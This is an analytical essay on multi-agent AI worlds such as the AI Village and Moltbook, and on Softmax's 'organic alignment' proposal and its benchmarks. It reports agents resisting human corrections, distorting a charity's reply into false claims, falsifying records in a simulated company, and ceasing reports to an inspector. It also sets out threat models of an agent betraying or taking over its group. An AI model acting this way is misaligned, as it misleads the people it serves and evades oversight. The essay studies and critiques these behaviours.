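The controlled tests varied the planner, not the owner. The full planner produced higher education scores on the task with several goals, but not on every task. When the task was to build wealth while studying, a version that skipped one layer of planning reached a higher education score (158 against the full planner's 125) and similar wealth. All versions did about equally well on the simple task of making chips. The researchers did not repeat the tests with different random starting points.

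These tests also showed how much the platform's code contributes to an agent's behaviour. On the chip task, only 40% of the steps the full planner proposed passed the check against the world's rules, and the checked plan was typically more than five times as long as the original. Many of the added steps had the agent move around, produce materials or recover energy. An observer who saw an agent eat before work might therefore credit it with foresight, even if the code had added the meal.

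### Visitors and operators in the AI Village

The agents of the AI Village work on the real internet instead of in a simulated town. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer, and *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours. The operators set most of the goals, such as running merchandise stores and reducing global poverty, but every few weeks the agents choose their own.

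The AI Village agents' first goal was to raise money for charity, working in what Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* calls "a shared chat room full of humans". In its launch post, the AI Village team wondered whether viewers would help or hinder the agents. Viewers hindered them by persuading one agent to make a computer game, another to watch cat videos and a third to give maths lessons in Spanish, but they were also the main source of donations.

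The four agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest, the research group that runs the project. A second fundraiser in 2026 raised $510 from 17 donors (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). By then the agents were much more capable, but visitors could no longer write in the chat. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to less interest from human followers, partly because the chat was closed and partly because AI agents were no longer a novelty.

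Kozobarich's account suggests further reasons for the drop. The agents had rules against contacting strangers, hesitated to open social media accounts, and put more work into proving that their campaign was genuine than into finding donors. Because the two fundraisers differed in so many ways, the drop is poor evidence of how much the visitors' messages had helped.

The agents' own descriptions can also hide what people contributed. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro described the group as "collaborating entirely on our own". AI Digest had given the agents their goal in a message on 2 April, so the claim could be true only of the work that followed.

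### Shared work, repeated work and disputes

The agents managed some joint work in the first week. They searched for charities and wrote up their findings, and the agent running on o1 made a spreadsheet to compare the charities. The group chose Helen Keller International and opened a donation page.

Agents also often repeated work. The 2026 fundraiser produced 29 campaign pages. Some may have served different purposes, but Kozobarich describes clearer cases, in which agents wrote guides for newcomers but never directed newcomers to them, or rediscovered lessons that were already in the Village's documents. Their memory design contributes to this. An agent decides what to save after every 40 actions and condenses its notes when they grow too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions without the doubts and reasons that accompanied them.

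The agents could waste as much effort by agreeing with each other as through poor memory. When they discussed how people might carry out physical tasks for them, one proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had praised and expanded each other's ideas into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. The project failed because it had grown too large.

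Disputes arose when the agents built a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and those that rolled a one became saboteurs who had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. DeepSeek wrongly decided that the uneven indentation in GPT-5's code spelled out a message made of the letters E and G, and the group voted GPT-5 out. On another occasion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. A second agent produced the logs, but others began to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised.

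The operators' announcement that there could be saboteurs may have prompted this suspicion. The agents' reluctance to accept corrections from people is harder to attribute to the game's rules. When a technical fault led the agents to vote Claude Code out, an operator explained what had happened, but they let the vote stand. One later recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Another time, the agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them so, they treated the correction as gaslighting, and an agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen to trust its shared experience.

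Agents could also distort messages from outsiders as they passed them on. The charity Heifer International politely rejected a benefits checker that the agents had built, probably with an automated reply. The agents began to cite the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and saved this claim in memory for later emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

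Some people became part of the project without choosing to. A programmer received an unwanted email from a Village agent thanking him for his contributions to computing, and Simon Willison, a software developer, investigated how this had happened. Kozobarich picked her examples from more than a year of activity, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Moltbook without a world

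Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, has posts, comments and votes but no town or economy. aivancity's *Agent-Based AI* reports that it grew within days from 700 agents to more than a million, registered by only about 10,000 people. If so, each person had about 100 agents on average, and a hundred accounts that agree may all be following one owner's instructions.

*How to Model AI Agents as Personas* (Amin, Salminen and Jansen, 2026) reports later totals of 2.6 million agents, 1.4 million posts and 12.2 million comments, so at least 1.2 million agents had never started a post. The agents that did post appeared to discuss technical fixes, the platform's growth and their own autonomy.

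Amin and colleagues sorted 41,300 Moltbook posts into five groups by meaning and treated each group as a type of agent. But their method always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and they didn't use the names of the agents who wrote the posts, so one agent's posts could fall into all five groups. The groups are a useful map of topics, but they can't show that agents had stable roles. The researchers then built a character from each group and had the five characters hold a discussion. In a test, 75% of the messages were matched to the right character, compared with 20% by chance. This shows that the simulated characters stayed distinct, but it doesn't show that real Moltbook agents do.

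None of this shows what share of the posts people wrote. aivancity claims that owners lose all direct control once their agent is registered, but anyone with the agent's API key could still post in its name. The screenshots that Harlan Stewart checked had gone viral because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary posts people wrote.

The share that people prompted is even harder to establish. If an owner tells an agent to write about machine consciousness, the agent may publish a post that no person has typed or read, but the owner still chose the subject. Amin and colleagues name prompts and owners' objectives as likely reasons why agents differ, but they did not measure either.

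### Agent, owner, platform or copied text

It can be hard to tell why an agent acts or speaks as it does. Suppose an AIvilization agent becomes a doctor, joins a trading alliance and writes in its portrait that cooperation matters more than efficiency. Its owner may have suggested all three. Or the agent may have chosen medicine for the pay and joined the alliance because it needed parts for a chip. It may have picked up the remark about cooperation from a neighbour or from the model's training text, or reached that view after several good trades. The causes are similarly uncertain for an accusation in the AI Village, a belief on Moltbook, and the results of leagues in which people coach coding agents.

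Separating these explanations takes both better records and deliberate changes to the world.

| Possible source | Records needed | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator | All instructions and messages with their times, and which agents share an owner | Assign instructions to agents at random |
| Platform | Rules, pay, standard prompts and any steps added by code | Swap the wages of two jobs |
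| Copied text | Everything the agent had read before it acted | Withhold or replace other agents' messages |
| The model's training | Model version and settings | Keep the memory and change the model; rename familiar jobs |
| The agent's experience | Its memory before and after each event | Start copies from the same point and give them different experiences |

The AI Village comes closest to having these records for its operators, because AI Digest publishes the messages that start each goal. AIvilization's researchers have both the portraits and the owners' messages, so they could check whether a portrait moves towards the content of the messages, and not only how far it moves. On Moltbook, the most useful records would be the owners' prompts and a log of whether each post came from an agent's program or from a person using the agent's key.

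Even good records may not yield a single figure for how much of an agent's behaviour is due to its owner. Suppose 10% of agents join an alliance when neither their owner nor their neighbours mention it, 30% when only the owner does, 20% when only the neighbours do, and 60% when both do. The owner's message then adds 20 percentage points when the neighbours are silent and 40 when they mention the alliance. A study that covered only one of these situations would badly misjudge the owner's influence in the other.

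Assigning messages at random within one town would also distort the result, because agents without messages still deal with those that receive them. If steered agents buy up the books, unsteered agents may start making them, and the difference between the two groups would include both effects. Researchers would need several copies of the town, some where owners can steer their agents and others where they can only watch.

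## Organic alignment: the proposal and how it is tested

The owners in AIvilization and the operators of the AI Village try to control agents with goals and commands. Softmax considers this a poor basis for safety once agents become very capable. Its head, Emmett Shear, co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. He wants agents to care about the groups they belong to, including the people in them, and thinks they could learn this by living in such groups.

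### From cells to societies

The argument in Softmax's *Align to flourish* has four steps:

1. Individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals. Because many different goals are possible, agents start out unaligned and need some process that brings their goals together.
2. Individuals who depend on each other can take on a common goal, which is the healthy development and flourishing of their group. Softmax calls this organic alignment.
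3. Evolution has produced it repeatedly. Cells formed bodies, animals formed packs and colonies, and people formed families, organisations and nations.
4. Artificial agents should therefore be able to learn it too, starting in small groups.

Complementary roles are central to the third step. A liver cell and a muscle cell do different things, but both keep the same body alive. Softmax regards the body as a new individual with its own goals, which are more than the sum of what its cells do.

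Softmax wants to repeat this at increasing scale. Once a small group of agents works well, it counts as a single larger agent and learns to cooperate with other such groups. With groups of eight, for example, three rounds would produce a population of 512. The company expects the learning to be difficult because every agent must find its role among others that are still looking for theirs. Humans would join only when the agents can handle enough complexity to align with them.

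The weakest part of the argument is the move from the first step to the second. Dependence gives an agent a reason to help its group, but it doesn't make the group's flourishing one of the agent's goals. In the orchard, for example, a harvester needs somebody to clean the river. One harvester might value the whole group's harvest, while another might value only its own apples and support the cleaner to get them. The two behave the same way until a machine takes over the cleaning, when the second no longer has a reason to share with the cleaner.

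The evolutionary examples are also weaker support than they seem. Evolution can't design a body from the top down, so the frequency of organic alignment in nature doesn't show that deliberate design would work worse.

### The case against control

Hierarchical alignment is Softmax's term for alignment by rules or commands, such as "obey this person's intent". The company says most AI labs rely on it. It argues that this control fails when the rules or the people in charge are wrong, and that a more intelligent subordinate is more likely to encounter such cases. It concludes that control works best on weak systems, where it matters least. Under organic alignment, a more intelligent agent should be better at working out what its group needs and adjusting its own behaviour.

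In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, a November 2025 conversation, Shear also argues that a very powerful tool is dangerous even if it does exactly what its owner wants, because people's wishes are often unwise. An agent that cared about others could refuse a harmful order. Shear supports building tools of limited power but objects to building superhuman ones.

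Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Shear in the same conversation. He sees no contradiction in a superintelligent system remaining a tool, and thinks of such systems as extensions of human agency. Krier shares Shear's doubts about settling the right values once and for all, but his model for a continuing process is liberal democracy, in which people with different values argue and coexist.

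Softmax's claim about intelligence compares a controlled agent with faulty instructions to an organically aligned agent that already wants its group to flourish. This comparison is uneven because intelligence would also help a controlled agent that sincerely tried to follow the intent behind its instructions, and it would help an agent in a group exploit the others if that was its goal.

Shear's fuller version of the claim, in Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, partly answers this. He describes alignment as an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. Members who value belonging to a group notice when they are drifting from it and correct themselves. Greater intelligence would make these corrections more accurate, but agents would still have to learn to value the group through training.

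### Crediting a policy for its team's results

Softmax's main test, the Alignment League Benchmark, draws teams at random from a population of policies and measures which policies make their teams do better (Softmax, *The Alignment League Benchmark*). Each team receives a collective score, so an agent can't do well at its teammates' expense.

Softmax's *CoGames*, the software package for the benchmark, calls the measure "Value Over Replacement Policy", or VORP:

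VORP = average team score with the policy − average team score without it

If teams average 14 points when they include a certain policy and 10 when they consist only of others from the pool, the policy's credit is 4. If teams average 8 with it instead, its credit is −2. One remedy for the credit assignment problem similarly rewards each agent for the difference it made, but the benchmark uses that difference to rank finished policies.

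Shuffling the teams improves on self-play because a policy that relies on a private convention should score poorly unless most of the pool shares it.

The average can still hide large differences between partners. If a policy raises the score from 10 to 22 in half its teams and lowers it from 10 to 6 in the other half, it also gets a credit of 4. A person joining one of these teams could not tell from the credit whether the policy would raise or lower that team's score.

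A policy that ignores its teammates and earns four extra points through its own skill gets the same credit of 4 as one that helps each of four teammates earn one more point. Softmax could tell the two apart by testing the policy with teammates that do nothing, since CoGames already includes an inactive policy.

A policy's credit also depends on the other policies in the pool. If they improve until teams without the policy average 13, while teams with it still average 14, its credit falls from 4 to 1 even though it plays as before. The league runs in seasons, and policies that pass a threshold in a qualifying pool move up to a competition pool, so a policy's credit in one pool doesn't carry over to the other.

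Most importantly for Softmax's argument, the benchmark doesn't show what an agent would do if it could gain by letting its team down. Both harvesters from the orchard would try to raise a collective score, so the benchmark measures how good a teammate an agent is when its incentives favour cooperation. Softmax plans to include people, and to build later versions in which agents would have to develop common goals and values instead of receiving a fixed goal.

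### Cogs vs Clips

The benchmark's first game is Cogs vs Clips. A team of agents, the Cogs, runs a colony on an asteroid and defends it against automated opponents called Clips. The Cogs gather resources, manage their energy and produce "hearts", which the colony needs to continue.

CoGames describes a version in which teams compete with the Clips for control of junctions on a map. At each time step, the agents receive a reward proportional to the territory they hold. An agent takes on a role by collecting equipment at a station.

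| Role | Main work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | Gathers resources and deposits them at junctions the team controls | Aligners to capture junctions |
| Aligner | Captures neutral junctions, at a cost of one heart and one unit of influence | Miners for resources; Scramblers to clear the way |
| Scrambler | Disrupts enemy junctions, at a cost of one heart | Hearts |
| Scout | One of the four roles, with its own distinct abilities | – |

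Agents see only part of the map. In the benchmark's description, they can communicate only by moving and by displaying symbols such as a heart or a pair of circling arrows. An agent that sees a teammate walking towards the mine must infer whether the teammate is going to dig or just passing through. It must also act in ways that others can understand. These limits prevent agents from announcing a plan in English and make the game a good test of whether policies can form conventions with strangers.

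The game is much weaker evidence about how roles arise, because the designers supplied the four jobs and made them depend on each other. Agents can discover which of them should mine, but the need for miners is built into the game. The name "Aligner" refers only to capturing junctions, not to the agent's goals.

### The move to coworlds

By 2026, the company had expanded its work from one cooperative game to a collection of games called "coworlds". The players are programs, and people take part as coaches and spectators. A person builds a player with a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software. According to Softmax, the pair enters the player in a league, studies its matches and improves its prompts, memory or training before the next round.

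Softmax's *Observatory* lists 44 coworlds, and many reward something quite different from a group's flourishing. In Polis, language-model agents mine resources, fund joint research projects and vote on laws, but whoever ends with the most hearts wins. In Cogsul, players elect a consul who taxes everyone and distributes the treasury, and there is also a single winner. In Zero Sum, eight pairs fight until one pair is left, and then its two members fight each other.

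Other games test teamwork with strangers. In one form of Paintbot, two entrants each supply four of the eight agents on a team, so each agent has four teammates whose policy its maker doesn't control. Agents can shout messages of up to ten characters, which only nearby players hear. In Jumper, which is fully cooperative, players climb on top of each other to reach a flag.

Shear's training plan helps explain this variety. In The Cognitive Revolution conversation, he compares it to how language models learn from all kinds of text before developers train them for particular tasks. Agents would first experience every kind of social situation, including forming teams, breaking them up and changing the rules. They would learn to infer what others want and how others will interpret the agents' actions. Developers would then train them further for the situations they care about.

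This is a plausible way to produce social skill, but a swindler also needs to know what others want and how to appear trustworthy. A league with one winner rewards that knowledge whether or not the agent cares about anyone. An agent's high rank would also depend partly on its human coach and the coding agent.

### The red and blue buttons

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for Softmax, gives the most detailed account of how the company might train social reasoning. It starts with a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives. If not, only those who pressed red survive. Agarwal uses the problem to show what he thinks current training lacks.

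Pressing red guarantees survival, so the usual game-theoretic analysis favours it. But everyone survives only if all press red or a majority press blue. In a group of 101 people, that means 101 red votes or 51 blue ones. If ten people press the other button by mistake, those ten die in a group that had settled on red, but nobody dies in a group that had settled on blue. The most deaths, 50, occur when blue falls one vote short of a majority.

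A voter who values other people's lives therefore needs to predict what they will do. If exactly 50 of the other 100 press blue, a blue vote creates a majority and saves those 50. If fewer than 50 do, it costs the voter's own life. Counting all lives equally, blue is the better choice when

50 × P(exactly 50 others press blue) > P(fewer than 50 do)

The table assumes that each of the others decides independently.

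| Chance that each other person presses blue | Expected lives saved by voting blue | Expected lives lost by voting blue |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 3.98 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.02 |

If the voter instead considers every number of blue votes from 0 to 100 equally likely, the two sides are equal. Agarwal acknowledges that a tie is possible but claims that red is still better under most assumptions. That is true for a voter who cares only about surviving, but not for one who counts all lives equally. The calculation supports his main point better than this claim does, because the right choice depends mostly on the population.

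Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length. He suggests that the quick answers follow "cached social policies", habits of cooperation learned from human text and from training to be helpful. He suggests that longer reasoning resembles solving the maths and coding problems that developers use to train it, so the model looks for the choice that is safest with everyone else's choice held fixed. He gives no rates and warns that small changes in wording can change the answers, so his explanation is a hypothesis about training, not a measured effect. The cached habits resemble the behaviour of the agents that contributed to a common pool when there was no risk to avert.

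Agarwal proposes "reinforcement learning from social evolution". Agents would train in worlds where bargaining, reputation, delegation, broken trust and binding commitments have real consequences, and they would earn reward for maintaining cooperation under pressure. He compares this to programming. Models learned to code by reading code, but became much more reliable once training included running their programs and checking the results.

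The comparison with a program that passes or fails a test is incomplete, because successful cooperation can still be harmful. For example, two companies can cooperate by secretly fixing prices. A reward for stable cooperation between the players would encourage this unless it also counted the customers' losses.

What training copies matters just as much. Suppose training repeats the button game and fills each new generation with copies of the survivors. Blue-pressers die whenever they are in the minority, and red-pressers never die, so selection can eliminate blue but never increase its share. If training instead copies whole groups according to how many members survive, and a few members always make mistakes, groups that settle on blue do better. Agarwal doesn't specify which kind of selection he means, and his essay contains no training results.

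### Shared genes and policing

The cells of a body have a reason to cooperate that most agents lack. They descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. In evolutionary theory, a gene for helping can spread when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Between cells of one body, r is close to 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between unrelated individuals it is about 0, and cooperation needs another explanation, such as repeated meetings or reputation.

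Agents that share one set of weights and a team reward are in a similar position to cells in a body, because training reinforces whatever helps the team and applies the change to every copy. An agent and a person don't share weights and may not share a reward. The comparison with a body is therefore more useful for understanding how copies of one model relate to each other than how agents relate to people, which matters most for safety.

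Shear accepts that bodies also have immune systems that attack abnormal cells, but he gives this policing a secondary role. In Complex Systems, he argues that most people avoid crime because they care about those around them, and the police deal with the exceptions. He says the same of cells, which act as if they care about the body and often destroy themselves when damage threatens to turn them cancerous.

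Human societies are his better example, because people do cooperate with strangers who share few of their genes. The self-destruction of damaged cells supports the objection at least as much as it supports his reply, because it is an inherited safeguard that evolved over a great many generations. The interviewer, Patrick McKenzie, gives much the same explanation. Agents have no such history, so developers would have to reproduce its results through training or build the safeguard in, which would be a form of control.

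Shear wants AI to develop beyond the level of a cell, into agents that understand they are part of humanity and choose to remain so.

### Cancer and coups

An agent may become so capable that its group can't stop it. Suppose membership of a group is worth 1 point per round and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. A betrayal brings 15 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, betrayal is worth 7.5 points, so a selfish agent stays. If the agent becomes more skilled and its chance rises to 80%, betrayal is worth 12 points, so it betrays the group. In this example, greater intelligence weakens the arrangement, contrary to Softmax's claim.

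Shear replies that an agent that cares about its group wouldn't want that kind of power. He says he would not press a button to become an all-powerful god, because that would be incompatible with loving his family. He regards an AI that tries to take over the planet as a kind of cancer, since it grows at the expense of the whole it belongs to. This answers the objection only if training can produce such care, which is the point in dispute.

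His second defence is to have so many AIs, which he imagines as hundreds of millions or billions, that others can respond when one goes wrong. He also imagines an AI police force to catch the worst. He still expects failures, and has compared those of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Any cell can become cancerous at any time, so the body must keep finding and containing small failures. A coup is rarer, but whoever carries it out gains control of everything at once.

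Whether cancer is the safer kind of failure depends on how much damage one agent can do. If one in a million agents turns hostile each year, a population of 100 million produces 100 hostile agents. If the others stop 99% of them, one still gets through every year. That may be tolerable if the agent can only steal money, but not if it can release a deadly virus.

The agents might also fail together. Cancers usually start in single cells, but copies of one model can share a weakness. Nearly all of the AI drivers, for example, avoided the less crowded road. A police force running on the same model might have the same weakness.

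Agarwal concedes much of this. He lists cancers, arms races, slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war among the products of cooperation in nature and society. He warns that groups of AI agents could learn to betray others and hide their motives faster than a single system would, and could settle into habits that are hard to change. He still thinks a world of many agents may be safer than one dominated by a single system, and argues that it may arrive whether or not anyone chooses it.

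### Who belongs to the group

Loyalty to a group can make its members treat outsiders worse. A commenter on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that organically aligned AIs could come to see humans as parasites on their group. The commenter also points out that organic alignment among people has produced rulers like Stalin and Mao.

Softmax's training order makes this worry more serious, because agents would first learn to depend on each other and only later meet people. In Cogs vs Clips, a Miner needs an Aligner, but neither needs a human. If agents can eventually do every job more cheaply than people can, mutual dependence will give them no reason to include people. Avalon-M1's agents already showed how narrow loyalty can be. As training went on, they largely stopped reporting concerns to an outside inspector.

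Shear answers that loyalties are nested. A person belongs to a family, which belongs to a neighbourhood and a city, and cares about the larger groups through the smaller ones. He wants each AI to grow up in a local setting that includes people and to learn its place there. He also thinks people must treat such AIs as members, because an agent treated as a slave would correctly conclude that it didn't belong.

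People can be loyal to both a small group and the larger one that contains it, but families also cheat their neighbours and nations invade others. The proposal needs some reason for an agent to side with the larger group when the two conflict. It also seems to require people in the first training groups rather than the last. Agarwal ends his essay by suggesting that humans may one day be the "vulnerable cooperators" who press blue and depend on others to do the same.

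### Sensible members and a false record

A group might go wrong even if every member has good intentions. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company with five AI agents and no human participants. The agents were responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk, and had to deal with a service failure at an important customer, a medical company.

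Each agent reported the part of the problem that concerned its own job. Finance mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision to hold back an approval. Engineering worked from that account and dropped the decision entirely, and operations updated the work order to match. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the story. The billing system ended up showing that the clock had stopped before the customer was due a credit, although the failure had lasted longer.

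A single agent given the same scenario did not drift into a false account, which suggests that dividing the work caused the error. But the agents in the group changed official records in ways that contradicted their own written reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that each agent in the group behaved well.

The experiment also shows only that such failures can happen. Several earlier versions of the scenario produced no failure. In some, the agents could all read the same persistent document, and in others their prompts included instructions to revise outdated explanations. These versions suggest remedies that are easy to implement.

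Softmax could fairly count this case in its favour, because the agents stayed within the jobs that their prompts assigned, and an agent that cared about the whole company might have looked beyond its own job. But even if operations had cared about the whole company, it would have needed access to the original evidence and a habit of checking it to discover that engineering's report was incomplete.

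### What Softmax has published

The company has mostly published arguments, games and software. Softmax's *Essays and research* includes Agarwal's essay and two from October 2026 by David Bloomin and Shear, but no paper reporting an experiment. One of the two, *The Field of AI Alignment*, surveys the main approaches and their weaknesses. The other, *Origins of Trust*, is about the trust in AI systems that every alignment plan must end with, and its summary contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. Softmax's *Media* also lists a technical talk from July 2025 on using multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation.

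Shear said in November 2025 that the company had made "some really interesting progress", but gave no figures. He hoped to reach the level of care a dog has for its pack, and said he didn't know whether person-level care was possible. He accepted that critics who think the project can't succeed could be right.

The published descriptions of the benchmark, the coworlds and the proposed training method contain no evidence of alignment with people. The benchmark's description mentions human participants as a future addition. CoGames lets a person take over a Cog with the keyboard in a game on their own computer, so Softmax could already run a small test.

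A useful test would train two sets of agents with the same team reward. Agents in one set would need each other in order to succeed, while each agent in the other set could do the whole job alone. Both sets would then play with unfamiliar people in a game with individual scores, where an agent could keep hearts for itself. Softmax's theory predicts that the agents trained to depend on each other would share more. Halfway through the game, the researchers would give the agents a machine that did the people's work. Agents that had only learned to use their partners should then stop sharing, while agents that had taken on the group's flourishing as a goal should continue.
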